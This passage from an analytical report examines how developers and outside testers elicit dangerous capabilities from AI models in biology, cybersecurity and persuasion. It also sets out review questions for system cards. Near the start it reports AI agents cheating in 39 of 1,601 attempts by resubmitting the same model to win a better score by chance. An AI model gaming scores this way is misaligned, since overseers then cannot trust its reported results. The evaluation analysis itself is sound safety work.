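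For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 tries.

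Of the agents' methods, 74% trained the small model on its own outputs, so they needed neither experts nor a teacher model. Larger training sets didn't raise the scores. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version.

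Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported as results came from cheating.

The study was about making models behave better, not bringing out a hidden skill. A model may need only a few examples to stop flattering users, but far more to learn to debug a protocol. The agents also needed several good benchmarks for the same behaviour, because the improvement from training against only one didn't carry over to others. For a capability such as virology troubleshooting, a team would be unlikely to have even two independent tests, and experts would have to write any more.

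### From writing examples to checking answers

Whether these methods remove the bottleneck depends mostly on how easy it is to check an answer. In cybersecurity contests, a model that succeeds occasionally can generate its own training data, and experts only need to supply the challenges. In laboratory planning, experts no longer have to write examples, but they do have to grade attempts, write rubrics or check that an automatic grader is reliable.

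A grader has to be very accurate when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted attempts that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and the model succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of the accepted attempts are correct. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only 17% are correct, and expert iteration would train the model mostly on mistakes. Hard tasks, which usually decide the result of a safety evaluation, therefore need the best graders.

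An expert can make up for a mediocre grader by checking only the solutions the grader accepts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the grader above would pass about 60 of 1,000 attempts, of which ten are correct. At 15 minutes each, checking these 60 takes 15 hours and costs $1,500, or $150 per correct solution, compared with $880 for a human demonstration. The expert has to check again after each round of training, because the model may have learned to make mistakes that the grader accepts.

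None of these methods replaces the test set, so at least half the cost of each domain's dataset in the illustrative budget would remain.

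## Comparing domains and judging whether elicitation was sufficient

Training has raised a model's score by more than 50 points on a programming test, while biology data raised another model's biology scores by about two points on average. The two experiments used different models and graders, and the programming model started at 6%, probably in large part because nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that biology has little left to elicit, or that the biology team did worse work. A reviewer deciding whether a developer did enough can't use a result from one domain as the standard for another.

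### Why gains in different domains are hard to compare

The share of the gap recovered depends on which score is used as the ceiling, and the available ceilings differ by domain. For the small Qwen model that AI agents fine-tuned, the ceiling was the official version's score, which other training had already reached. For gpt-oss-120b on protocol debugging, the ceiling was human experts' score, which the model may have been unable to reach with any training. If so, the 6% of the gap that training closed could be nearly all that was recoverable.

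Refusals can be mistaken for inability, and some models refuse more than others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with its separate biology filters switched off. An early variant rarely refused in a test about evading biosecurity screening. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often with its filters off. Someone who compared the two models' scores in that configuration could mistake greater willingness for greater skill. SecureBio also tested a variant with no biological safeguards, which avoids this problem.

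Answers also differ in how easily they can be checked. A program can confirm that an attacker broke into a practice network, but most biology tests rely on a substitute for the real task. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Finding them is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The form of the question matters too, since many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list with London, Paris and Rome.

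Some developers now make the effort to collect stronger evidence. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The answers come from real laboratory work, and the model can't have learned them from the internet. But 21 results is a small sample, and getting more would mean persuading more scientists to share work before they publish it.

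Saturation can also distort comparisons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two tests of the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym. Astra therefore closed all of the gap to a perfect score on ExploitBench and 17% of it on ExploitGym, although the domain and the two models were the same. We also can't tell from a perfect score how much harder a test the model could have passed.

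Task difficulty has a similar effect. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the same two models on finding flaws in real software and hardware. Success rates rose by 49 points on easy challenges, 15 on medium ones and 22 on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. These are differences between models, but a gain from fine-tuning would depend just as much on the mix of tasks.

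*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to match the improvement from a given method. Suppose a model scores 40%, and a similar one trained with ten times the compute scores 50%. A prompt or fine-tuning method that raises the first model to 50% has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Epoch AI reports that some methods improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost.

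The unit works only if scores rise with training compute, and evaluators have to measure that relationship separately for each test. It doesn't work on a saturated test, and it has no sensible value for refusals, because more training compute doesn't make a model willing to answer.

### Five domains side by side

The table gives a well-documented gain for each of five domains. Most of the figures come from experiments described earlier. The cybersecurity figure comes from Google's Project Naptime, which applied basic elicitation techniques to CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests originally run without them. The persuasion figure comes from a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how far chatbots changed people's opinions in political conversations.

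| Domain | Usual grader | Data available | Documented gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program that compares final answers or checks proofs | Large public sets | 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500 | Reinforcement learning on one problem, mostly through better formatting |
| Code | A program that runs tests | Large public sets | 6.1% to 58.9% on HumanEval | Fine-tuning of a pretrained model by an AI agent |
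| Cybersecurity | A program that looks for a flag or confirms a break-in | Many contest puzzles, few realistic networks | 5% to 100% on one class of CyberSecEval 2 tests | Basic elicitation without fine-tuning |
| Biology | An answer key, an expert or a laboratory test | Public questions, but little on hands-on technique | 0% to 62.5% on long-form risk questions | Removing refusals |
| Persuasion | People whose opinions or actions may change | Conversations, each of which needs a participant to show its effect | Up to 51% more persuasive | Further training |

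In the first four rows, most of the gain probably came from something generic, such as formatting, instruction-following, better tools or a willingness to answer. None of the four shows what expert-written examples can add. The closest evidence is the 2.2 points that biology data added to gpt-oss-120b's average, but much of that data wasn't expert-written either.

Persuasion is the only domain here in which experts can't reliably grade the work. A professional speechwriter can produce a demonstration, but only an audience's response can show whether it persuades, so collecting graded examples requires recruiting participants. The 51% figure is relative. If a conversation moved opinions by 10 points on average, a model that was 51% more persuasive would move them by about 15.

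### Do stronger general models need less domain data?

In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's generic post-training raised GPT-4's score by 26 points, and METR's own work added only eight more. The 26-point gain was about as large as the gain METR's most elaborate agent got from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

METR wanted the numbers to help set a safety margin, and listed reasons why they could be too high or too low. It had excluded some groups of tasks on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded, which probably exaggerated the gains, since weaker versions would mostly have scored zero on those tasks too. But METR may also have understated the gains, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, which offered supervised fine-tuning without access to the weights. METR also found that two popular open-source agent scaffolds scored lower than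 its own simple one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can create an elicitation gap.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Three later results are more directly relevant, though each depends on the training and help the model had.

#### Capture-the-flag contests in 2025

*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the score of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Also in August, OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b on such challenges had produced no clear improvement. Three months of ordinary model development seem to have raised scores far more than training on a domain dataset did.

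But the August score belongs to GPT-5, a general model, and the November score to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version specialised for programming. Programming data is close to cybersecurity data, so the gain could be transfer from a neighbouring domain. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it trained either model or how many attempts each had. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked its recent gains particularly to models working on their own for longer.

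#### The UK's hardest practice network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a series of models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that requires 32 steps to take over. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. How the two models compare depends heavily on the measure. Opus 4.6 scores zero if testers count only finished attacks, but about 70% as high as Mythos if they count average steps.

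AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

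The models worked without human help, and OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards. AISI had also made a setup error that gave the models extra starting access, and no defenders were trying to stop them. The 12 successes in 12 runs are good evidence of a high success rate, but they don't show that success is certain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

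The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack skills increasingly emerge from general improvements in autonomy and programming, without explicit training. This judgement about a trend doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained these models on cyberattacks, because an outside tester can't see everything a developer trained on.

OpenAI still builds specialised models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a cybersecurity-specific model, in August. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-5.6-Cyber, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two generations domain training could have closed.

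For these models, the bottleneck was making a hard enough test. AISI spent five months on a network that the first new model to try it could already solve, and a training dataset could hardly have raised a score of 12 out of 12.

#### Protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Scientists normally use models trained on biological data in this domain.

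*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that GPT-6.2 first designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate, but the two rates don't come from a side-by-side test.

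In this experiment, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so the 10.9% is the result of GPT-6.2 and those models together. The second experiment had better results, but its task was easier because the model only had to rewrite parts of antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies (66%).

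On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7%, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The results show that a general model can approach a specialised one without using it during the design step. They don't rule out a role for domain data, because developers may have trained the general models on the large public databases of protein sequences and structures.

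#### How far this goes

General progress has been uneven across domains. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest network, but SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models on its biology benchmarks and no distinct jump in capability. Saturation may explain part of this, because the earlier models were already highly capable on the same benchmarks.

Specialised training doesn't give a consistent advantage either. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April 2026. It beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in a test of literature review and protocol design, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

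Better general models probably reduce the need for domain data where a program can grade the work, since developers can train on many such tasks and the skills overlap with ordinary programming. The case is weaker for hands-on laboratory technique, where less of the knowledge is written down and the tests are less like the real work.

### The dispute over what developers should do

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued that companies were leaving out an important kind of test, in which they specially train a version of a model to find out how far it can go on a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. In his view, only OpenAI had committed to this testing, and public reports contained limited evidence that it was doing so. He wanted every leading company to adopt the practice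 and to make partial improvements in the meantime.

One reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people later build better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions. Adler largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have a specialised version in house and don't seem to test it either. Another reader, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the testing would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. They had agreed that fine-tuning would come later.

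Developers who instead test a helpful-only model can reply that one such model serves every domain and removes what is often the largest obstacle. They can also argue that their ordinary training already includes many similar tasks, and that outsiders can't freely retrain a model whose weights stay on the company's servers.

How well private weights protect a model depends on the developer's security and on whether it sells fine-tuning access. A thief with the weights could train the model on anything, and METR's 2024 experiment shows that outsiders could already fine-tune some hosted models through a paid interface. A developer can test whether ordinary training has left little for fine-tuning to add by fine-tuning the model in one or two domains, and it can publish the result. It is plausible that little is left to add in programming and cybersecurity, but to claim the same for tacit laboratory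 knowledge, a developer would need better evidence than its general experience.

The two sides also disagree about how much effort is enough, a question Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave open. If testers only have to match a motivated attacker, Adler's demand is reasonable when that attacker could get the weights and a dataset, but excessive when they can only type prompts.

OpenAI has since done some of what Adler asked for. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) reports tests of a newer life-sciences model on protocol debugging, laboratory troubleshooting and virology, and also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Testing this model addresses Adler's complaint about specialised versions that already exist. However, a model trained to help with drug discovery may be far less dangerous than the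 worst an attacker could make, because its developer didn't choose the training data to make it dangerous.

### What rules and company policies require

The EU's Code of Practice ties testers' effort to that of likely misusers, so testers need to fine-tune on a dangerous task if those misusers realistically could. A developer that relies on a helpful-only model can comply, but it must be able to justify its assumptions about what those misusers could do.

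OpenAI's policies treat one-time elicitation as a lower bound, so a low score can't settle a classification under them without some allowance for later improvement. The size of that allowance is a matter of judgement, and there is little evidence to base it on. METR's eight points came from 2024 agents on mostly harmless tasks.

METR's guidelines are more specific about procedure but remain voluntary. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete this level of elicitation within a month. It acknowledged that finding and correcting failures takes a lot of labour, and that testers can overestimate a model by treating a real failure as spurious or underestimate it by missing an easily fixed limitation.

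Time may be the hardest requirement for testers to meet. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. It had 15 working days, five fewer than the Code of Practice's suggested minimum for most evaluations. The model's configuration changed before the last six of those days.

### Questions for a reviewer

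Batalis suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. An elicitation report calls for a few more questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, is a good worked example because outside testers have also described parts of the assessment.

1. Could a higher score change the decision? In cybersecurity it couldn't, because OpenAI already places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its framework. Weak elicitation there would have hidden only how far past the threshold the model was. In biology, the card has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical". A reviewer should concentrate on any level that OpenAI concluded the model had not reached.

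2. What did the tests measure? Bio-Probe measures whether the model can predict the outcome of an experiment, which might help a researcher choose what to try. It doesn't measure whether a novice could carry out the work. Turner also quotes a description of a laboratory automation test in which the model modified the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. A good result supports a claim about planning and running a simulated workflow. Spilled samples and contaminated cultures don't occur in a simulation unless somebody programs them in.

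3. Which results counted towards the decision? The card lists some evaluations as informing the "High" or "Critical" assessment and others as additional information. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory. A reviewer should spend the most time on the tests that counted and ask what score would have changed the outcome, and whether the company fixed that score beforehand. METR asked for such criteria in its review of gpt-oss-120b and did not get the thresholds.

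4. Which version did the testers use? SecureBio had one with the outer filters off, one with no biological safeguards and several with full safeguards. AISI had versions without cyber safeguards. This is good practice, since refusals are unlikely to have lowered the main scores. A reviewer should still check that each number in the card comes from the version with the fewest restrictions, and that the final model isn't more capable than the one the testers saw.

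5. Did the testers have enough time and computing? AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. With 12 runs and a median of 15.4 hours, it presumably ran several at once. Four days can be enough when a computer does the attacking and the grading. Expert work in biology is much harder to speed up in this way, so SecureBio's 15 working days were probably the tighter limit.

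6. Did anyone read the failures? For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy there were none to read. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures matter more, because they are the reason for thinking that capability jumped between models. If Sol kept losing its connection or running out of budget, part of the jump could be an elicitation gap in the older model. In biology, a reviewer should ask for the share of wrong answers that were refusals, formatting errors and factual mistakes.

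7. Could the model have seen the answers? Bio-Probe uses unpublished results for this reason. OpenAI had the same worry about GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, so it built another version of the test from software flaws of June to August 2026.

8. Did anyone train the model on tasks like those in the test? SecureBio's variants shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards. Its results therefore show what removing safeguards does, but can't show what biology training would add. For an attacker who can only send prompts, that may be sufficient. For one who steals the weights, a reviewer should ask for a fine-tuned comparison, even on a single skill such as protocol debugging. OpenAI may already have something close to one, because it published the GPT-Rosalind-6 results 18 days before the GPT-6.2 card. Wherever the two documents share a test, the difference in scores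 gives a rough idea of what specialised training adds, provided that both models started from a similar base.
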